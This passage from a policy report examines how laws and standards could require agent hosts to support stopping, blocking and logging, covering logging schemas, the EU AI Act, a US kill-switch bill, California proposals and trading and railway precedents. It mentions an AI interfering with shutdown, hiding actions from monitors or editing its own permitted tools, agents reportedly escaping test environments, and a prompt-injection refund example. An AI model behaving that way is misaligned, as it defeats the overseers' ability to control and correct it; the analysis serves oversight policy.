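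A host can reduce missing log entries by recording each request before acting on it and refusing to act if it can't write to the log. This makes accidental gaps rare, although a vendor could still build a host that skips the step. It also means that a full disk would stop refunds. The ISO/IEC draft leaves this choice to the vendor and calls only for documentation of how the system handles failures, such as a log that runs out of memory.

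### OpenTelemetry, OCSF and ISO/IEC 24970

Three existing efforts, each begun for different readers, partly cover how to record what an agent did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data in debugging traces. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events that lets a security team search records from many products together. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out what AI systems should log. The Trace layer of the OWASP Agent Control Standard builds on formats of this kind.

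OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name, version and conversation. It requires every record of an agent's run to include the type of operation and the model's provider. It requires other fields, including the agent's identifier, only when they apply or are available. A vendor that never gives its agents identifiers can therefore leave that field out and still follow the conventions.

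The conventions are still in "Development", the project's label for material that may change, and they have changed often. A history of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026) lists revisions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), and that repository had no official release by 21 August.

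OpenTelemetry tells existing products to keep using the old field names by default until a customer opts in to the new ones. This avoids breaking customers' systems, but it means two hosts that support OpenTelemetry can label the same fact differently. An overseer who searches for the provider field by its new name will find nothing from a host that still uses the old one, and might conclude that the agent did not run.

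OCSF is closer to an audit log, but its support for agents is recent. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, which converts the format's development version 1.9.0, includes a profile for AI operations that covers models, retrieval systems and agents. Splunk's *Elevating Security* explains that a profile is a set of extra fields that can be attached to many types of event. A security product could therefore record a database query in the usual way and add that an agent made it.

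Without agreed fields for agents, OWASP's samples describe each tool call as ordinary software activity and put the tool's arguments, the session and the model in "unmapped", a section for data with no place in the standard format. A security tool could read the date and the name of the database without special preparation, but would need OWASP's guide to interpret the rest. Two vendors could both produce valid OCSF records that arrange the most important details differently.

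ISO/IEC 24970 is the furthest along as a formal standard. National bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft. The European version would help companies meet the logging duties in the EU's AI Act.

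The ISO/IEC draft standard is also the least specific of the three about format. It says that an entry "can include" a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Vendors choose which events to log according to risk. They must make connections between events traceable, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. An annex gives an example of a data structure, which vendors don't have to use. They must document the structure they choose, so an overseer could write a translator for each vendor's log.

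A regulator could cite the draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 for a functional duty to keep logs, but the standard would not make logs from different vendors interchangeable. For that, the regulator would have to choose the log fields itself. It could borrow field names from OpenTelemetry or OCSF, but it would be wise to cite a specific version, since a rule that referred to "the current conventions" would change whenever either project renamed a field.

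### The precedent of flight recorders

Airliners have carried compulsory recorders for more than half a century. The flight data recorder stores measurements, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds.

US rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record at least 88 specified measurements, including altitude, airspeed, heading and the movements of the pilots' controls. Investigators therefore know what data to expect from any airline's aircraft. The data recorder must keep at least 25 hours of operation. Voice recorders have generally kept two hours, after which new sound replaces old.

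Two hours of audio has proved too little for cockpit voice recorders to keep. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio investigators needed. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25 hours. The problem would be worse for agents, because their errors can be much harder to notice than a blown-out panel. A shop may not discover a wrong refund until it checks its accounts at the end of the month, so an incident recorder for agents would have to cover weeks.

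US law also restricts who may hear the voice recording. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, may not release the audio to the public, but it may publish the parts of a transcript that are relevant to the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge can give the parties access to the recording only after reviewing it in private and deciding that a fair trial requires it, and must then limit its further use. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, does not use voice recordings to fine them or take away their licences. By contrast, inspectors use the devices that log truck drivers' hours to catch drivers who break the rules.

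The law protects flight data less strictly than cockpit voice recordings, and the same distinction works well for agents. The tool, the amount, the verdict and the time resemble flight data. Prompts and customers' emails resemble cockpit speech, because they are more revealing and investigators need them less often. A law could require hosts to keep both kinds of record but make access to prompts and emails much harder.

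Flight recorders are a limited precedent because they capture the speech of a few professionals who know they are being recorded, whereas an agent's records contain the words of customers who may not know that an agent read their email. Aviation also has an independent investigator with the staff and legal powers to read the recordings. No comparable body exists for agents in general, so a law that only required a recorder would not settle who could unseal the records.

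### Prompts, arguments and privacy

A customer who reports a broken kettle may give a home address and phone number and mention a family illness. All of this enters the model's prompt, so a full recording would preserve it. Tool arguments can be just as sensitive, since they may include card details, medical terms or the passwords a host uses to reach other systems.

OpenTelemetry deals with the risk by leaving out the chat history and the model's instructions unless the deploying organisation chooses to record them. This protects customers by default, but it leaves engineers without the text they most need. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, points out that people can rarely explain a bad answer from a language model without reading the prompt, whereas they can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data.

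Redaction has the same drawback. One of OWASP's sample records stores a database query with a question mark in place of the customer's number. The record shows that the agent looked up a customer but not which one, so it wouldn't help someone find out whether an agent had opened their file. Redacting emails can also hide an attack. If the kettle customer's message had contained hidden instructions to raise the refund to $640, a log without the message would show the wrong amount but not the cause.

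Limits on access keep the evidence intact, but a thief or a court could still obtain the sensitive text. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, vendors should keep logs for a long time only where law or regulation requires it. Outside parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Logs should include user identifiers only "where privacy permits", so a compliant log could omit the person behind a task.

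A host can delete a customer's email without breaking a hash chain if it stores the email separately and puts only the email's hash in the chain. Removing an email stored in the entry itself would change the entry's hash. If the customer later produces a copy, comparing hashes can confirm that it is the same message. Hashing alone doesn't protect short or predictable data such as card numbers, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match. The host can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the data before hashing and destroying that value when it deletes the data.

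These techniques make a compromise workable. A compulsory audit log could contain the seven fields above, with secrets such as passwords removed and a pseudonym in place of the customer's name. The prompts and messages would go into a sealed incident recorder that deleted them after some weeks unless someone reported a problem. The shop would be unable to explain errors discovered after the deletion, and strangers might still read customers' messages after an incident. For an agent that only searches product descriptions, the audit log alone would probably be enough.

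## What AI laws and bills ask for so far

The main laws and bills on stopping and logging AI systems require these capabilities but leave their design to the vendor. None of the measures below would make agent hosts accept a common set of commands, and most regulate the company that supplies the model without mentioning the host. The European Union's duties are the most detailed, but they won't apply before December 2027. In the United States, the main shutdown proposals are a bill in Congress and a set of recommendations in California.

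### Stopping and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for stopping and logging apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education and the administration of justice.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Under Article 14(4)(e), those people must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the halted system does no further harm, which may differ from being off. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which is close to being able to block an action.

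Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26, unless another law sets a different period.

A vendor could meet all of these duties without offering the pause, block and log commands described in the proposal for hosts. Article 14 requires a halt, but it doesn't require the system to save its place in a task and resume later. It also gives the controls to "natural persons", meaning human staff, so a button in the vendor's own app would be enough even if no outside program could press it. A shop with agents from five vendors might have to use a separate app to stop each vendor's agents.

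Article 12 likewise gives the purposes of a log but generally not its contents. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For those systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The EU has thus shown that lawmakers can write a short list of log fields into a statute.

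*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the most thorough legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents, strongly criticizes the stop duty. It argues that people often can't follow an agent's work in real time, and that halting or reversing it may not be technically feasible. Someone has to specify in advance what should trigger a kill switch, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

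The point about triggers applies mainly to automatic switches, since a person can press a stop button in a situation nobody foresaw. The point about safe states is harder to answer, because an immediate halt, like a refused action, can leave a customer with a half-finished refund. A safer stop would complete or cancel the open refund and start nothing new. The vendor of a general-purpose host can provide a way to halt, but it doesn't know which tools the shop will connect, so the shop would have to define which state is safe for its own tasks.

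But the Act requires less of the shop than of the vendor. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, and suspend it when it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Even if the vendor builds every hook an overseer needs, the shop could leave them all unconnected.

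Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments that postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies with the most capable models can comply. The code requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model but, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, doesn't discuss emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents.

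### Whether the EU Act covers a general-purpose host

The EU AI Act has no category for agent hosts. It regulates AI models and AI systems, and the European Commission's guidance treats an agent as a system because it combines a model with an interface. A vendor that sells a host and a model together as a finished agent is therefore the provider of an AI system.

A host that comes without a model is probably only a component. If the shop downloaded one, connected a model and put the resulting agent to work under its own name, it could become the provider. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will receive, but it exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools. The developers of an open-source host such as OpenClaw could therefore have no obligations to the shop under that rule.

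Even a finished agent has to meet the stop and log duties only if it is high-risk, and refunding broken kettles isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its vendor can't know every use in advance. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials also show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

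Suppose a vendor's terms forbid customers from using its agent to screen job applicants, but its user guide explains how to rank a folder of CVs. Under the draft guidelines, the agent would probably be high-risk despite the terms. The vendor would then have to build a stop control into the product. If it sold the same product to everyone, the shop would get the control too, even though the shop's own use was not high-risk.

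A customer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the shop began using its support agent to screen applicants, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the June amendments, the original vendor would have to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. That exemption could leave the shop responsible for a stop control it has no way to build.

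The Act therefore covers some general-purpose hosts, but coverage depends on how vendors describe them and how customers use them rather than on what they can do. An agent that only reads CVs and ranks applicants is generally high-risk, whereas one that can send a shop's money to strangers may not be. A law on interruption would more sensibly start from the side effects an agent can cause.

### The European standards

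Technical standards will supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, the law presumes that a product that follows it meets the legal duty it covers. Vendors may comply another way, but they then have to show that their method is good enough.

Two draft standards are relevant to what a host does. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The other draft is the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard that lets each vendor choose its own data structure. In mid-2026, Gardhouse and colleagues reported that the standards for high-risk systems were due by the fourth quarter of the year, and found that existing standards did not yet reflect the features particular to agents.

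This is the most plausible route to a common interface under the Act as it stands. If the oversight standard defined a stop command and the behaviour that must follow it, many vendors would adopt that command to get the legal presumption. Vendors themselves would largely decide what the standard defines, since most of JTC 21's members come from industry. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" only if the standards process fails.

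### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a shutdown bill on 23 July 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the press release that announced it, describes a duty on developers of the most powerful AI systems. The text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to require covered companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

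- stop inference, which means stop running the model
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut the technology down

The bill doesn't explain how stopping inference differs from shutting the technology down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

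All four capabilities work at the level of the model or the account, so they share the limits of any model-level shutdown. The provider couldn't tell the shop's host to finish an open refund first, and a host with a fallback model might carry on. The bill doesn't require anyone to pause and resume an agent, block a single tool call or log an agent's actions in any particular form.

Suspending particular accounts would usually do less damage than withdrawing a model from everyone, but the company must be able to tell which accounts to suspend, and Anthropic could not do that in June.

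#### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers technology whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company is covered if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it operates such technology, or a system that incorporates it
- it makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar
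- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year

The bill could reach some host vendors because it refers to systems that incorporate the technology. For example, a company that sells a hosted coding agent built on another company's model would appear to meet all three conditions if it earned $600 million from the agent last year. However, the four capabilities suit such a company poorly. It could stop sending requests to the model, but it couldn't stop inference on the other company's servers.

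A small host vendor would fall below the revenue threshold, and the shop would fall far below it. A free open-source host may earn nothing. The bill also exempts companies that supply the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering both the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security. Later updates might therefore cover more hosts or exclude them all.

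#### Standards, orders and penalties

The Secretary would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered technology. The rule requiring the four capabilities would be due in 90 days, so companies might have to build their shutdown systems before the Secretary publishes the standards. The bill doesn't specify whether the standards should include common commands.

The bill would also let the Secretary order a company to act after a "covered incident". The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request wouldn't suspend the order. Once the company confirmed that it had complied, the government would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or a similar review.

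Some covered incidents are catastrophes, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Others have no minimum level of harm, such as an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or changing its safety restrictions without permission. An agent editing the file that lists its permitted tools could qualify even if nothing else went wrong. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but a model's provider might never learn of one that happened inside a customer's host. The bill does not require hosts to pass that information on.

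The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, so ignoring an emergency order for a week could cost a company $140 million. A minor violation or technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the "lame duck" session after the November election, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

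### California

Two years before the federal bill, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the models they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported his objection that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models. The objection is also relevant to agents, since a smaller model with access to a payment system can do harm that a larger one without tools cannot.

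SB 53, the law California adopted afterwards, requires much less. It has applied to developers of frontier models since 1 January 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, describes its requirements as largely about public reporting. In 2025, California State Assembly staff compared SB 1047 with an amended version of SB 53. The amended version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to be able to do so.

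Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with Executive Order N-9-26, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, including a way to require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It put no duties on AI companies. It also focused on models. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) described the proposal under consideration as an emergency shutoff for frontier models.

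The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its two main recommendations on shutdown are that companies develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, with outside verification, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). There is a separate dispute over who should hold this power.

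Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The report goes further here than the federal bill, which requires companies to maintain the capability but schedules a check only after an emergency order. A demonstration in advance could reveal a faulty switch while there is still time to repair it. It would show only that the developer can stop the model, not that the shop's host can bring an unfinished refund to a safe state.

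Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and have the state set safety, security and transparency standards, with reference to national and international ones. Such standards could eventually cover oversight commands, but the recommendations that the governor's office and Lost Coast Outpost list are about developers and auditors, not hosts.

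The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions, require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and monitor agents in use. This advice is closer to what a host does than anything in the US proposals. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't define a common set of commands.

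South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect the same month. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, to arrange human supervision and document their safety measures. As in the EU, these duties depend mainly on the field of use, so the shop's refund agent would probably not be covered.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services already impose a narrower duty. If someone uses a publicly available service to break the law, the provider must respond with steps such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. This duty resembles the account suspension in the US bill. It does not give an outside overseer control over the user's agent.

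### How the instruments compare

Nothing in the table below requires hosts to provide a common interface. The standards that the EU is drafting, or those that the US bill and the California report propose, would come closest, but someone would still have to decide that each standard should cover hosts and define commands for them.

This is partly because lawmakers have concentrated on models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in US and international legislation, all of them for developers of frontier models. It also finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If that pattern holds, a mandate for agent hosts would be more likely to pass once vendors shared an interface that the law could copy, but the two leading specifications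 are too new to serve as that shared interface.

The table leaves out several other federal proposals, including Senate bill 5417 and the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Function or common interface | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems, including some host vendors | A stop control, human override and automatic logs | Function | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
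| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent overseers, suspension of risky use, retention of logs | Function | Adopted; same dates |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model providers that sign it | Assessment of loss-of-control risk | Neither | In use; voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large model providers and possibly the largest host vendors | Four shutdown and suspension capabilities | Function, with voluntary standards | Proposed |
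| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | Full shutdown of models they control | Function | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model developers | Mostly public reporting | Neither | In force |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | State agencies | Recommendations on a kill switch | Neither | Issued; report published |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Large developers, if enacted | Proof that they can shut models down; obedience to emergency orders | Function | Recommendation |
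| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody; it advises organisations that use agents | Limits on tools, human approval, monitoring | Function | Published; voluntary |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering high-impact AI | Human supervision and documentation | Function | In force |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services | Action against users who break the law | Function | In force |

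## Requiring a function or requiring a common interface

Laws that require a way to stop an AI system currently leave the design to the vendor. Requiring a common interface would most help organisations that run agents on several hosts, and would do little for those that use only one. It would also commit every vendor to the same design, which might prove poor. Regulators have tried both approaches with other technologies. In automated trading, they required firms to be able to stop their systems but let each firm choose how. On the railways, they required one company's trains to respond to another company's control system.

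### One host and twelve hosts

Suppose the shop's support agent runs on its only host. Under a functional duty, the vendor has to supply some way to pause the agent, block a refund and read the log, and the fraud team has to learn only one set of controls. If the team wants its monitoring software to send the commands, an engineer can write a connector, a small program that translates them into the host's format. A common interface would save the shop from writing that one connector.

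Stopping agents is harder for a retail group with twelve hosts from twelve vendors. Suppose a thief steals a password that all its agents use, and each vendor offers only a stop button in its own app. If finding and pressing each button takes three minutes, the last agent stops after 36 minutes. The group could write a connector for each host so that one program could stop all twelve agents in seconds, but it would have to repair a connector whenever a vendor changed its format. With a common interface, one program would work with every host.

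A common interface saves more work as the market grows. If five monitoring companies each want to support the same twelve hosts, they need 5 × 12 = 60 connectors without a common interface. With one, each monitoring company and each host vendor implements it once, for a total of 5 + 12 = 17 implementations. For one monitoring company and one host, a common interface creates more work, because it requires two implementations instead of one connector.

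The group could get much of this benefit from a stricter functional duty that requires every vendor to publish commands a customer's software can call, in any format. The EU AI Act doesn't go that far, since a button for human staff satisfies it. Published commands would make the twelve connectors possible, though connectors are easy to get wrong. The three adapters that bar-capsule wrote for the OWASP Agent Control Standard all used the wrong message format at first.

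Connectors also can't remove differences in behaviour. A connector can send each host the right command for "pause", but one host may finish the current tool call before it pauses, while another abandons the call halfway. A law could deal with this by defining the function more exactly, for instance by requiring a paused host to let a payment in progress finish and to start no others. That would give overseers consistent behaviour without a common message format.

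A common interface would make tests easier to compare. A tester could send every host the same pause command during a refund and publish the results side by side. With separate formats, the tester would need a connector for each host, and a fault in the connector might cause a test to fail. The group could also change vendors more easily, because it could keep its rules and staff procedures.

### The costs of fixing a design in law

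The main danger is that lawmakers choose a design before anyone knows whether it works. For example, Microsoft changed the verdicts in its Agent Control Specification within months of launching it in June 2026. A law that copied the June version would have required every vendor to keep a design that Microsoft had abandoned.

A rule requiring a common interface takes time to correct, because a regulator usually has to propose a change, invite comments and then publish a final version. Hosts and overseers' tools would also have to change together, since an old host may not recognise a new command. A vendor that changes its own format has to warn only its own customers.

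A common interface also tends to include only what every vendor can support. Suppose one host can cancel a refund for an hour after sending it, and the other eleven can't. If the common commands don't include cancellation, an overseer's tool that relies on them can't cancel the refund, even on the host that allows it. The vendor could add a private command, but the group would again need a connector to use it.

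All of these drawbacks depend on how much the law specifies. Requiring a pause command and a reply confirming that the agent has stopped is fairly safe, because almost any future host will need something like them. Specifying the exact contents of the session history is riskier, because developers haven't settled what information a check needs.

### How Knight Capital lost control of its orders

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reported in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that Knight had installed new code over the preceding days, and that a technician had failed to copy it to one of the program's eight servers.

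The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them out until the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made the function stop, and never retested the function. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending out small orders without stopping.

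The program made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Managers saw a large position building soon after trading began, but their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, gave no automatic warning and could not block orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the program, so engineers looked for the fault while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated the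 old function there too and increased the losses.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had one that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the program that sent orders to the market had nothing comparable.

#### The rule that Knight broke

Knight was already subject to a functional duty. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and its last requirements took effect a year later. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, but it lets each broker decide how to design them. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

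Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC found that the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

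The Knight case is weak evidence for a common interface. Knight was in the same position as the shop with one host, because it ran the program itself and its own staff needed to stop it. A standard stop command would have helped only if someone had known when to send it, and Knight's engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The rule's main weakness was that a firm could conclude it complied without any outsider testing whether it could stop its program. A standard interface would have made such a test easier to design, but the law would still have had to require one.

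### Kill switches in European trading rules

The European Union requires a more specific result. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. The rule took effect in January 2018, about a year and a half after the European Commission adopted it.

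In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, told firms that they did not have to connect their separate trading systems so that one button could cancel everything. A firm may combine switches and written procedures to suit its own systems, but a single decision by the firm must lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders, or of any group of them.

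A similar duty could require the retail group to be able to stop its agents on all twelve hosts with a single decision. The law would not need to specify a message format. But the group would depend on its vendors, whereas a trading firm can always write software that cancels its orders, because exchanges publish the formats in which they accept orders and cancellations. RTS 6 can leave the interface unspecified partly because exchanges already provide one. An equivalent duty on organisations that use agents would work only if host vendors also had to publish commands that software can call.

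Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its program after twenty minutes, it would still have owned shares it didn't want. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures, because suddenly withdrawing every order can disturb a market. Regulators therefore had good reason to let each firm decide how its stop should work, and the same reason applies to agents that move money.

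### The dispute over Regulation AT

The fullest argument about how much detail to put in such a rule took place at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required trading firms, the brokers that handle their accounts and exchanges to have specified kinds of risk control. Some trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC and hand over their source code on request, without a subpoena.

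The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records the response to the proposal. The first consultation brought 54 letters, with objections to the three levels of control, the registration requirement, access to source code and "one-sized fits all rules". A reopened consultation brought 19 more, all of which raised concerns. In November 2016 the CFTC reduced the three levels to two, but critics still considered the proposal too prescriptive, and some said its costs outweighed its benefits. The commissioners withdrew it in mid-2020 by three votes to two.

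Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that the proposal would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Since 2015, futures trading volumes had grown by more than half and computers had become much faster. This is the usual lock-in argument, although Tarbert did not identify any listed control that had become useless or harmful. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, argued that exchanges and firms had their own reasons to prevent failures and had already adopted suitable controls.

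Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, replied that the problem had not gone away. In the autumn of 2019, message traffic in one interest-rate contract reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange then increased its penalties and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam believed that mandatory message limits could have prevented the episode. The case partly supports both sides, because the exchange fixed the problem without a rule, but only after it had happened.

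The CFTC replaced the proposal with three principles. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions. Behnam pointed out that the new text was three sentences long and required little that exchanges weren't already doing. He also thought its undefined terms left exchanges unsure what the CFTC might demand after the next failure. A vague rule can therefore be a problem for both the companies it covers and the public it is meant to protect.

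The commissioners adopted the principles in December 2020 by four votes to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Commissioner Dan Berkovitz had opposed the withdrawal of Regulation AT but voted for the principles. He called them "an incremental step" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020).

In the consultation described in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), the large exchanges and trading associations supported the flexible approach. Better Markets and other public-interest groups called the principles imprecise and argued that exchanges have different incentives from the public. The CFTC answered that it could enforce broad principles, and cited its 2019 case against a clearing house that had failed to manage its risks properly.

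Exchanges had about seven months to comply. That short deadline is weak evidence of how quickly a functional duty can change an industry, because the CFTC believed that exchanges were already dealing with most or all of the risks. Kill switches and automatic cancellation after a lost connection were in use before the rule.

Regulation AT would not have created a common interface either. The dispute over it was about how closely a regulator should specify controls, who should register, and who could see source code. That dispute supports caution about long lists of technical requirements, but it is not direct evidence about a shared pause command.

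### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train when its crew fails to. It continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the slope and curves of the track. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), PTC warns the driver first and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. The crew can't release the brakes until the train has come to a complete stop.

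US safety investigators had recommended automatic train control since 1970, but railways had installed it on only part of the network. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring 102. Investigators believed that the commuter train's driver had been texting. A law took effect 34 days after the collision that required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on most main lines with passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carried certain toxic materials.

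#### Why the systems had to work together

American railways often run trains on each other's track. At Chatsworth, one company's commuter train and another's freight train shared a line. A control system that worked only with the commuter company's locomotives would not have stopped a freight train whose driver missed a signal. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 briefing for Congress, relays a report that the cost of also equipping freight locomotives was one reason the line had no such system.

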